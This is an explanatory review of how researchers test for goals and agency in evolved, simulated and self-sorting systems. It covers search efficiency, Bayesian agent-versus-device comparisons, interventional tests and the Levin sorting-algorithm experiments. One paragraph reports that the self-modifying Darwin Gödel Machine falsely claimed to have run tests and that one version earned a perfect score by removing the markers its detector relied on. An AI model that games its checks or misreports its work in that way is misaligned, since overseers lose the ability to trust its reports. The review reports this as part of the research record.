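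The inhabitants of *TerraLingua* (2026) are language models that gather food, reproduce, die and leave written records for others. An observer called the AI Anthropologist, also a language model, reads the logs and describes what happened without intervening. Unlike a measure that researchers fix in advance, it can describe things that nobody listed, but its descriptions still come from human concepts. It reported cooperative norms and a division of labour, which are easy for it to recognise because both it and the inhabitants learned from human writing.

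A cellular automaton called rule 18 is a simpler example of how much the description matters. Its output looks largely random, but Cisneros (2022) shows in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* that a suitable filter reveals moving boundaries between different regions of the pattern. Most people looking at the raw output would miss them. Adams, Jacopin and colleagues (2024) note more generally, in *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution*, that observers never see every possible state of a system and have to choose which variables describe it. Trying many filters and measures can work, as rule 18 shows, but it works less well when nobody knows what a successful filter would reveal.

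### Repair with and without training

Experimenters who grow patterns can at least choose which abilities to train, and then look for others. After the lizard pattern had healed without being trained to, Mordvintsev and colleagues trained new rules, this time erasing random circles from some of the patterns before each training step. The patterns grown by these rules repaired themselves much more reliably. They also repaired rectangular cuts, which the training had not included.

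Repairing an erased circle shows that the training worked, and repairing a rectangle shows that the rule had learned something more general than how to fill circles. The first lizard's untrained repair is the most surprising. Apparently, a lizard with a missing piece was still close enough to the stable state created by training to return to it, as a ball pushed up the side of a bowl returns to the bottom. The lizard's recovery is more complex than the ball's because different cuts require the cells to grow different parts, but one local rule produces all of this growth.

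Evolving a system to repair itself doesn't guarantee full repair. *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata* describes simulated robots with a rule that researchers had evolved specifically to regrow lost parts. The robots recovered only some of their shape and mobility.

### Evolved code that people can read

Some recent evolutionary systems produce results that are easier to examine. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, produces ordinary computer code. A language model suggests changes to a program, replacing random mutation. An automatic test scores the result, and the best programs become starting points for further changes.

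One of AlphaEvolve's programs found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra. AlphaEvolve also produced a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google says the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. The company preferred this rule to one from a neural network partly because engineers could read it, predict its behaviour and correct its mistakes.

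In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues applied a similar approach to a program that writes software. The program, which relies on a language model, rewrites its own code. The researchers keep an archive of versions that can produce further versions. Over 80 rounds, the program's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another set of programming tasks. A human programmer might have made many of the same improvements, such as better tools for editing files and a step that compares several attempted solutions.

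Readable code also helped Zhang and colleagues catch a false success. The program sometimes falsely reported that it had run tests, so they asked it to fix this and scored new versions with a detector for false reports. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. Like Layzell's radio, this version scored well without doing what the experimenters wanted, but Zhang and colleagues could read the code change responsible.

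Programs like these are probably less alien than Thompson's circuit, because people can read the language they are written in and the changes come from models that learned from human code. But readable code can still be hard to understand. Someone can verify each line of the 48-multiplication method without seeing why it works. Much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's ability also comes from its language model, which evolution left unchanged and whose inner workings are much harder to read than the code around it.

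### How capable they are

The best evolved programs can now outperform every earlier human solution to certain problems, as AlphaEvolve did in matrix multiplication. A computer can score each attempt at these problems exactly, and a program that solves one usually can't do anything else. The Darwin Gödel Machine's abilities are broader, but it started with a language model that could already program.

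Nobody has shown that a system evolved without such a model can learn a wide range of new tasks. This is reasonable evidence that systems with a fixed target can't, because their makers measure what they do and usually want them to do more. It is weaker evidence about open-ended worlds such as Tierra and the populations of random code, because researchers have seldom given the programs in them a new problem to solve. Those programs have copied themselves, exploited one another and competed for space, but researchers have mostly tested them for copying, diversity and complexity.

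## Tests that look for goals in behaviour

Before researchers can give one of these programs a new problem, they need some idea of what goal, if any, it pursues. But an observer can call almost any outcome a goal once it has happened. Three research groups have proposed tests that a system could fail. One group compares the system with a random search, another compares two ways of predicting its behaviour, and the third changes the effects of its actions.

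### Faster than a random walk

Chis-Ciure and Levin define search efficiency as

*K* = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent),

where τ_blind is the average cost of reaching the goal by a random walk and τ_agent is the average cost for the system. The cost can be in steps, seconds or units of energy. If a random walk needs 10,000 steps and the system needs 50, the ratio is 200 and *K* is about 2.3. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each further point means that it is ten times more efficient.

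The observer first has to write down a problem space. Besides states and moves, Chis-Ciure and Levin's version specifies what resources each move uses, which moves are ruled out, how good each state is, and how far ahead the system can look. The random walk used for comparison has to follow the same rules as the system, because handicapping it would make any system look intelligent.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. They estimate from measurements of wandering cells that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the amoeba's time at 100 seconds, so *K* is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula for the random walk would halve its time and lower *K* by 0.3. The figure of 100 seconds is more doubtful, because they also report that the amoeba pushes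 out a bulge of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If each bulge carries it forward by that distance, the journey takes about 500 seconds and *K* is closer to 1.5, which is still far better than chance.

The second example is the flatworm that grows a barium-tolerant head. In the original experiment, about 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known gene sequences changed their activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a change in one particular set of ten of these, out of 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets. They calculate that 100,000 stem cells, each trying a new set every 30 hours, would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. The worms took 37 days, so *K* is about 21.

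Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative because it leaves out many genes and the later steps that control proteins. But they assumed the number ten, and the same calculation gives very different results for other numbers:

| Genes that must change together | Time for a blind search | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |

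If two genes were enough, a blind search would take only slightly longer than the worms did. *K* also falls to about 8 if the search chooses ten genes from the 132 that Kapsetaki and colleagues found. The estimate assumes that only one set of genes works, and *K* would fall by about 6 if a million sets did. The worms' score of 21 therefore depends more on the assumed size of the problem than on how well they solved it.

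### A ball in a valley

A ball rolling downhill can score as well as the amoeba. On a slope 100 steps long with a wall at the top, a random walk from the wall takes 10,000 steps on average to reach the bottom, because the average time grows with the square of the distance. If the ball takes 100 steps, *K* is 2. On a slope of a million steps, *K* would be 6, although the ball would behave in the same way.

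The formula doesn't exclude the ball, but Chis-Ciure and Levin's definition of intelligence adds two conditions that might. One is that the rating of states should reflect the system's own goals. This is hard to apply, because someone has to decide whether the ball has a goal of being lower down. Chis-Ciure and Levin also can't exclude the ball merely because it follows a slope, since a mathematical extension of their theory equates the best search with the steepest descent of a quantity called free energy.

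Their other condition is that the system reaches its goal despite unforeseen obstacles. If someone digs a deep hollow halfway down the slope, the ball will roll in and stay there, while a random walk will eventually get out, so the ball does worse than chance. This condition is essentially James's test, and it works only if the observer measures *K* both with and without obstacles.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. A goal-directed system must be organised so that it tends towards states that keep it viable. Settling into equilibrium is not enough, nor is having a goal assigned from outside. This excludes the ball, but it also seems to exclude Thompson's tone circuit, because Thompson chose its task and the circuit does nothing to maintain itself. The rule may suit living things, but it is too narrow for judging what an artificial system can do.

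### A planner or a fixed rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two descriptions of a system. A device follows a fixed rule that links inputs to outputs, while an agent usually chooses the best action for some goal. If both descriptions are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)],

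where P(path | agent) is the probability that the agent description gave to the observed path. The better a description predicts the system's moves, the more probable it becomes.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle can move up, down, left or right. The triangle can be treated as a device that responds only to its last move and to what is in the cell ahead, or as an agent that is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes.

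Four moves are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the triangle starts facing right and moves right, right, up and right, always with an empty cell ahead. Suppose also that each move is the single best one for reaching the red balloon and a wrong one for reaching the other balloons.

| Move | Last move | Probability as a device | Probability as an agent heading for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1/4 | 1/2 |
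| Right | Right | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Up | Right | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| Right | Up | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| All four | | 1/240 | 1/5 |

The device description starts by giving the four moves equal probability in each situation, then adjusts the probabilities according to what the triangle does. When the triangle moves up after moving right twice in the same situation, that move therefore has a low probability under this description. The agent description starts with no estimate of how reliably the triangle makes the best move, so it gives that move a probability of one half, which rises each time the triangle makes the best move.

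The observer also doesn't know which balloon is the goal, so each gets a quarter of the weight. The red balloon contributes 1/20 and the other three together 1/540, for a total of about 0.052. The device's total is about 0.004, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 93%. If the triangle had moved right four times towards the red balloon, the device's total would have been 1/35 and the probability of an agent only 64%. A straight path is weaker evidence of a goal because a simple rule predicts it almost as well.

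Orseau and colleagues' longer paths gave these results:

| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | Agent, if goals can change | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 |
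| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The calculation can detect a goal even when the agent pursues it clumsily, as the third path shows. The result also depends heavily on the observer's assumptions. On the fourth path, the device description was better by about a trillion to one when Orseau and colleagues didn't allow the agent to change its goal. On the random path, both descriptions did worse than giving every move a probability of one quarter. The odds of 12 to 1 show only that the device description did less badly than the agent description, not that the triangle was following a rule.

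They also discuss some familiar objects. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain the shape of its path, which Newton's laws predict directly. The same applies to the ball in the valley. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's move-proposing network is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its vast list of numbers.

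MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a scale. They measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does, allowing for the system's level of skill. If a mouse goes towards cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on the cheese scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 on average. A random guess between two directions scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese and one that always avoided it would both score 0.69, because the cheese would predict their behaviour equally well.

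Both methods have trouble with the evolved robot that memorised a route across a room. It makes exactly the same moves as a planner heading for the exit, and listing them all takes a long description. Agents and Devices could easily classify it as an agent. Moving a chair into its path would reveal the mistake, which a recording of its successful runs would not show.

### Changing what an action does

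In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build such interventions into their definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

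If a thermostat's heater started to cool the room instead of warming it, the thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

Imagine two thermostats, an ordinary one that follows a fixed rule and another that learns which switch position warms the room. While the heater works normally, an observer couldn't tell them apart however long they watched, because both turn it on below 20 degrees and off above. Opening a window wouldn't help, because both would run the heater for longer. The experimenter has to reverse the heater's effect, so that turning it on cools the room, and leave it reversed long enough for the second thermostat to learn the change. In a cold room, the ordinary thermostat will then keep the heater on and make the room colder, while the other will learn to leave it off.

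Interventions can also separate a goal from the means of reaching it. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Heading left is then better, and a mouse that is after cheese will switch once it has learned about the change. Next, the experimenter makes the supply of cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse now ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

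Kenton and colleagues reach a different conclusion if they include the thermostat's designers. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent. Similarly, a trained program whose policy no longer changes is usually an agent only when combined with its training process. By this reasoning, Thompson's finished circuit isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone swapped the effects of its two outputs. If the effects had been swapped for the evolutionary run that produced it, the run would have found a circuit with the opposite outputs.

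This test suits simulated worlds, because their makers can rewrite the effects of any action. A failure is still hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system may fail because it lacks an ability rather than a goal, and tests models on rearranged grids of equal difficulty. A system can also fail through bad luck. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives the example of a poker game that the best player loses. An experimenter therefore needs repeated trials and some evidence that the system could have learned the new arrangement in the time it had.

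### Whether the observer's choices decide the result

Each test depends on something that the observer supplies:

| Test | What the observer supplies | Ball in a valley | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search efficiency | A problem space, with a goal and a cost for each move | High score unless something blocks it | Better than chance |
| Agents and Devices | Candidate goals and rules, with a weight for each | Device | Borderline |
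| Discovering Agents | A set of variables and ways to change their effects | Not an agent | Not an agent without its designers |

Researchers can miss a goal if they choose the wrong candidate goals or variables. If the triangle had been heading for an unmarked corner of the grid, Orseau and colleagues' four candidate goals would not have included it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a variable can make a different one appear to be the goal. If nobody recorded the cheese, for example, the mouse's position would look like its goal.

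A careless choice of what counts as a goal can also make a system appear to have one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if a system's own actions count as the goal, any system with a fixed response to each situation gets the highest possible score, because whatever it does meets that goal. They avoid this by measuring goals through effects on the world.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict about agency depends on such choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a definition with four parts, and argue that each part needs its own choice:

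| Condition for agency | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What counts as inside | A person's stick may be part of the person or of the surroundings |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to include | A wall falls, but a wrecking ball supplied the energy |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so |
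| It adapts | Which changes count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They offer a philosophical argument for this and leave a formal proof to future work.

Their examples show that a verdict depends on the frame, but it needn't be arbitrary. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone who measures it in the same frame gets the same answer. Similarly, once an experimenter has chosen the thermostat's switch, the heater and the temperature as variables, the experimenter can't choose whether the thermostat adapts to a reversed heater. The finding that the thermostat alone doesn't adapt is compatible with the finding that the thermostat and its designers together do, because the two findings are about different systems.

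Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues joke that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Nobody could use this goal to predict anything about the rock that they couldn't already predict from physics. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible standard. An observer can apply this standard by choosing a frame on one set of runs and testing it on another. The separate test is needed because an evolved program with 20 recorded variables has about a million possible sets of variables. Some sets will seem to reveal a goal by chance, but few of those will still predict the program's behaviour in new runs.

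An agent is easier to miss when the test's result depends on the frame. An observer can choose a reasonable frame, run the test properly and correctly report that the test shows no agent in that frame, even though another frame would have shown one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there isn't one.

### New problems and learning

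A system can pursue a goal without being very intelligent, as a thermostat does in Pezzulo and Levin's weak sense of "goal". Chis-Ciure and Levin cite the psychologist Nicola Clayton, who distinguishes problem-solving that transfers to new contexts from built-in rules of thumb and learned associations. An amoeba could get a *K* of 2 from inherited chemical machinery alone. To show more, it would have to reach food where the inherited response no longer works.

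Transfer tests can go wrong if the experimenter has misidentified the goal. Suppose a robot has evolved in rooms where a lamp always stands beside the exit. The experimenter moves the lamp to the opposite corner and adds unfamiliar obstacles. If the robot gets round them and stops at the lamp, it has solved a new problem, but an experimenter who records only whether it reached the exit will count this as a failure. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish a system's true goals, which should predict its behaviour in changed conditions, from goals that only happened to fit its behaviour in the old ones.

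Learning within a lifetime adds evidence that the system didn't inherit the whole solution. Suppose a random walk needs 10,000 steps to solve each of ten similar problems, and a program needs 1,000 steps for the first but only 50 for the tenth. Its *K* has risen from 1 to 2.3. The tenth problem might have suited it better, so the experimenter should give that problem to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the other nine. If the fresh copy needs about 1,000 steps, the first program has probably learned something useful. In an evolving population, the experimenter would also have to stop the programs from reproducing during the test, because the population could improve as better programs replaced worse ones, even if no program learned anything.

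Learning that doesn't transfer to new tasks can be quite limited, as seems to be the case for the gel that improved at Pong. A program that gets faster at one maze may have memorised its turns. If it also gets faster at mazes it has never seen, it has learned something about mazes in general.

Researchers could run a similar test on the flatworms. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, worms that have adapted to barium lose their tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, and a second exposure destroys their heads within 24 hours. The worms may still have retained something useful from the first exposure, which would show if they regrew tolerant heads much faster than worms of the same age that had never been exposed to barium.

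## A test applied: do self-sorting lists solve problems?

A flatworm has so many genes and cells that an undiscovered mechanism could always explain its tolerance of barium. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, avoided this problem by experimenting on lists of numbers that sort themselves. The lists did not evolve, and few people would call them intelligent. But Zhang and colleagues report that the lists dealt with obstacles that their rules contain no instructions for, and the rules are short enough for anyone to confirm by hand that no such instructions exist.

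They chose sorting as a model of bodily development because an embryo has to put its organs in order from head to tail. Some animals can correct a wrong order. When tadpoles have their facial features in the wrong places, the features move to the right ones as the tadpoles become frogs.

### Numbers that move themselves

Normally, one program looks at a whole list and moves the numbers around. Zhang and colleagues instead treated each number as a cell with its own small program, and ran all the programs at once. They adapted three textbook methods:

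| Method | What each cell does |
|---|---|
| Bubble sort | Swaps with its left neighbour if that number is bigger, or with its right neighbour if that number is smaller |
| Insertion sort | Swaps with its left neighbour if that number is bigger, but only once the cells to its left are in order |
| Selection sort | Takes the leftmost position if the number there is bigger, and otherwise tries the next position to the right |

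All three put lists of 100 numbers in order. The researchers then froze one, two or three cells to represent damaged tissue. Some frozen cells never started a swap, but other cells could still move them. The rest could not move at all. None of the three has a rule for handling a frozen cell or for checking whether the list is getting closer to the right order.

Zhang and colleagues followed each list's progress with a score called sortedness, the share of cells that are bigger than the cell to their left. The first cell always counts as correct. A shuffled list scores about 50% and a finished one 100%. Sometimes the score fell for a while and then rose by more than it had fallen. The researchers call this delayed gratification and measure it as

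*D* = (rise − fall) / fall,

so a fall of two points followed by a rise of three gives 0.5. They compare it to Romeo's way round the wall in James's example, since he has to move away from Juliet before he can reach her.

For bubble sort, *D* averaged 0.24 with no frozen cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Zhang and colleagues point out that a random walk also sometimes moves away from the goal, so a fall followed by a rise proves little. But they argue that random backtracking would not become more common as they froze more cells, and conclude that the lists backtrack in response to obstacles.

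### Where the dips come from

A list of five numbers with nothing frozen already shows delayed gratification. In 2 4 1 3 5, bubble sort allows only one swap, between 4 and 1:

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 5 | 4/5 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 5 | 3/5 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 5 | 4/5 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 5/5 | 0 |

The first swap puts 4 and 1 in the right order but leaves two new pairs of neighbours out of order, 2 before 1 and 4 before 3. Sortedness falls by one fifth and then rises by two fifths, so *D* is 1.

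The last column counts every pair in which the bigger number comes first, whether or not the two are neighbours. At the start these pairs are 2 and 1, 4 and 1, and 4 and 3. Each bubble-sort swap reverses one such pair and doesn't change the order of any other, so the count falls by exactly one each time. By this measure the list never moves away from its goal. Sortedness falls only because it leaves out pairs that aren't neighbours.

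The experiment's own figures support this. A list of 100 numbers contains 4,950 pairs, and shuffling puts an average of half of them, 2,475, in the wrong order. Bubble sort took 2,449 swaps on average and insertion sort 2,483. If swaps had often undone earlier progress, both would have taken many more.

Selection sort can swap cells that are far apart, but each swap still moves a smaller number to the left of a bigger one. Each swap therefore reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order by at least one. Freezing a cell doesn't change this under any of the three methods, because it prevents some swaps without allowing new ones. If distance from the goal means the number of pairs in the wrong order, none of the lists can do what Romeo does.

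### Getting past a frozen cell

Suppose the list is 3 2 1 and the 2 cannot move. Bubble sort swaps only neighbours, so the 3 and the 1 cannot get past the 2 and the list stays unsorted. Selection sort can swap the 3 and the 1 directly, which puts the list in order.

The same happens in long lists. For bubble sort, a cell that can't move is a wall, and the numbers on either side sort themselves separately. It is possible to calculate how many cells should then end up smaller than their left neighbour in a list of 100, if the frozen cells are in random places:

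| Immovable cells | Expected errors if bubble sort never passes a wall | Measured for bubble sort | Measured for selection sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The measured errors for bubble sort are almost exactly what the walls alone would produce, so the lists were not finding a way round.

The walls might also explain why *D* rises with the number of frozen cells. An immovable cell in the middle of the list leaves two stretches of about 50 numbers, which together need only about half as many swaps as the whole list. Sortedness still climbs from about 50% to nearly 100%. Fewer swaps mean fewer chances for it to fall, so its rises should be larger relative to its falls. Cutting the list in two at that point would have the same effect, even though neither half would have an obstacle to respond to. This explanation doesn't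 cover frozen cells that others can move, and it may not account for the whole increase even with walls.

A frozen cell can also change the score by changing how much sorting there is to do, so random backtracking and a response to obstacles are not the only possible explanations. The rise in *D* doesn't depend on cells acting for themselves, because Zhang and colleagues also found it when a single central program ran the textbook versions of bubble sort and insertion sort.

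Selection sort has a better claim to solving a problem. It leaves about one error for each immovable cell, which is close to the best possible result, since a frozen number in the wrong place must be out of order with a neighbour. In an example from the paper, the number 3 can't take the third position because the cell there is frozen, so it takes the fourth. This is a modest case of reaching an end by different means, but the rule already sends a cell to the next position when a smaller number blocks the swap, and the same fallback works when a frozen cell blocks it. Although selection sort handles frozen cells best, it also shows no clear link between *D* and the number of them.

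The self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than the textbook versions for both kinds of frozen cell. The self-sorting version of bubble sort made no errors with one movable frozen cell, because the cell's neighbours could still pull it into place. The self-sorting methods also differed a lot. With three movable frozen cells, selection sort averaged 13.24 errors and bubble sort 2.64.

### Clusters of cells with the same rule

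Because each cell runs its own program, Zhang and colleagues could also mix two sorting methods in one list by assigning each cell one of them at random. All the mixed lists still sorted themselves completely. During the sorting, cells with the same method tended to gather next to each other, which the researchers had not expected.

To measure this, they counted the share of neighbouring cells that had the same rule. It starts at about 0.5 because the rules are assigned at random. It also returns to 0.5 at the end, when each number's position depends only on its value. For a control, the researchers gave all the cells the same rule but attached two different labels to them. The control also rose above 0.5, since any quantity that fluctuates will sometimes be above its average, so the fair comparison is between the two peaks:

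| Rules in the list | Peak with different rules | Peak in the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

In a list of 100 cells, a difference of 0.07 is about seven more matching pairs of neighbours. Zhang and colleagues report that the clustering was statistically significant, and with 100 runs of each mixture it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect is much smaller than it looks when compared with 0.5.

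They attribute the clustering to speed. Selection sort finishes a list in about 1,100 swaps, less than half as many as the other two methods need. Cells with the faster rule would reach their positions first and form clusters, which the slower cells would break up as they arrived.

Four numbers are enough to see how this could work. Let S mark a cell that uses selection sort and B one that uses bubble sort, and suppose the S cells happen to move first:

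| List | What has just happened | Matching neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 4B 3S 2B 1S | Start | 0 of 3 |
| 3S 4B 2B 1S | 3 took the first position | 1 of 3 |
| 1S 4B 2B 3S | 1 took the first position | 1 of 3 |
| 1S 3S 2B 4B | 3 took the second position | 2 of 3 |
| 1S 2B 3S 4B | 2 swapped with its left neighbour | 0 of 3 |

No cell has information about its neighbours' rules. The S cells gather on the left because their rule sends them there, and the B cells end up together on the right. The last swap puts the numbers in order and breaks up both groups.

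Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation with lists in which each number from 1 to 10 appeared ten times. Equal numbers can stand in any order, so a finished list can keep its clusters. Clustering lasted to the end in the two mixtures that contained selection sort, and reached about 0.7 in the mixture of selection and insertion sort. It peaked early, at 0.63, in the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, whose speeds are similar. The researchers took this as support for their explanation, but the explanation doesn't account for the small amount of clustering between two equally fast methods. That clustering may come from timing, because insertion cells must wait until the cells to their left are in order.

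### Two ways to read the results

Zhang and colleagues regard the clustering and the delayed gratification as abilities that nobody programmed. They accept that everything the lists do follows from the rules, but say that everything animals do likewise follows from the laws of physics. They think people who know a system's parts can still be wrong about what it can do, and that only experiments will reveal its abilities. They also suggest that the clustering might have a target level, such as 0.69.

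The alternative is that both results are by-products, one of how the researchers scored the lists and the other of rules that work at different speeds. Similarly, the beach explains most of the turns in the path of Simon's ant. The worked examples support this reading, at least for bubble sort. But they don't contradict the researchers' point about surprise, because computer scientists had studied these methods for decades and nobody discovered the clustering until someone mixed them.

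In Thoughtforms Life's recorded discussion *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Levin asked whether cells might cluster because neighbours with the same rule are more predictable. Friston, the neuroscientist behind the free energy principle, thought the cells could be described as making predictions, but that ordinary self-organisation didn't require this. He suggested looking for an energy function, a quantity that falls as the list sorts itself. The number of pairs in the wrong order is such a quantity, but it doesn't depend on which rule each cell follows, so it can't explain the clusters.

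Other criticism has been informal. vladiim's forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* argues that once each number acts for itself, the researchers are studying a collection of simple agents rather than the original methods, and that researchers have known since the Game of Life that such agents can produce complex patterns. A critique from the podcaster Brett Hall, who devoted an episode to the experiment, *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (2026), prompted the post. The objection is fair for the clustering, which needs cells with different rules, but it doesn't explain the delayed gratification, which the textbook versions also showed.

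*Truth Bubbles* (2025), an informal attempt to repeat the work, used lists of 16 numbers and a different method, radix sort. It also found delayed gratification, but suggested that the measure and the experimental design had produced it. It adds very little evidence, because it gives its author only as "Generated Analysis" and the number of runs as 1,000 in one place and 10 in another. A website unconnected with Levin's group, *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, lets visitors watch similar lists sort themselves.

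Adam Goldstein, the paper's second author, lists the company Astonishing Labs as an affiliation and acknowledges its support. The researchers have published their code, so others can rerun the experiment.

### Experiments that could decide between them

A rerun could record the number of pairs in the wrong order as well as sortedness. For movable frozen cells, it should include a control where no cell is frozen but a few skip some of their turns. If *D* rises by the same amount in the control, having fewer active cells is enough to raise it. If *D* rises only when cells are frozen, the researchers could save the list just before a cell meets a frozen one and run two copies from there, one with the obstacle and one without. They would have to fix the order in which cells act, because each cell runs as a separate process and the computer may otherwise schedule them differently in each copy.

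A test of selection sort needs an obstacle that the algorithm's fallback doesn't cover. For instance, the experimenter could forbid swaps between cells more than ten positions apart, so a cell with a distant target would have to reach it in stages. If the list still sorted itself, it would have taken a route that the rule doesn't describe. The experimenter could then compare that list's search efficiency with that of a list that chooses at random among the permitted swaps.

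To test whether speed causes the clusters, the experimenter could give every cell the bubble-sort rule but let half of them act only every other turn. If the fast and slow cells formed separate clusters, that would show that a difference in speed is enough to cause clustering. The experimenter could also slow the selection-sort cells in a mixed list to the speed of the others and see whether the clusters disappeared.

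Whether clustering is a goal is easier to settle. In a finished list where every number appears ten times, the equal numbers can be rearranged so that cells with the same rule are as far apart as possible, and the list will still be in order. If clustering were a goal in Pezzulo and Levin's weak sense, the cells should then start to regroup. But none of them would move, because every rule requires one number to be smaller than another before they swap, and no cell has a bigger number anywhere to its left.

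## What looking inside an evolved system can show

The rules of the self-sorting lists are short enough that an observer can prove clustering isn't a goal. Most evolved systems are much harder to analyse, and an observer who has already tested one thoroughly may wonder what more they could learn by looking inside it.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test without working anything out. Its programmers list every hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster",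 because the programmers thought of every clever remark.

Nobody writes an evolved system's answers in advance, but Block's conclusion doesn't depend on programmers having written them. He holds that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by a cosmic accident, because it would still only look things up. He claims only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, not that an intelligent system must work as people do. If Martians behaved like people but processed information differently, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

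One objection is that no such table could exist. On one estimate Block considers, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so a conversation of 100 such sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

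The reply is also a partial concession to him, because defining intelligence as sensible behaviour without an impossibly large table or search adds a condition about what happens inside. Behaviour is still evidence under this definition, since a physical system can store only so many answers. Makers of evolved systems usually know how big those systems are. For example, each program in the random-code experiments had 64 bytes, or 512 bits. If one of them correctly answered 1,000 different yes-or-no questions, it couldn't be using a table with one bit for each answer.

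*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. Talking to the machine after the hour is up would be one way to expose it through behaviour. Block replies that people can't talk forever either. If someone objects that people could with unlimited memory, he answers that this is already a claim about how their minds work. His reply protects his argument about the definition, but a longer conversation would still be a good practical test.

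### Information beyond the sensors

If some internal processes count against intelligence, others may count in its favour. A common candidate is an internal representation, a state inside a system that carries information about the world beyond what its sensors currently supply. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a way to measure this information. Their formula is equivalent to

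R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M),

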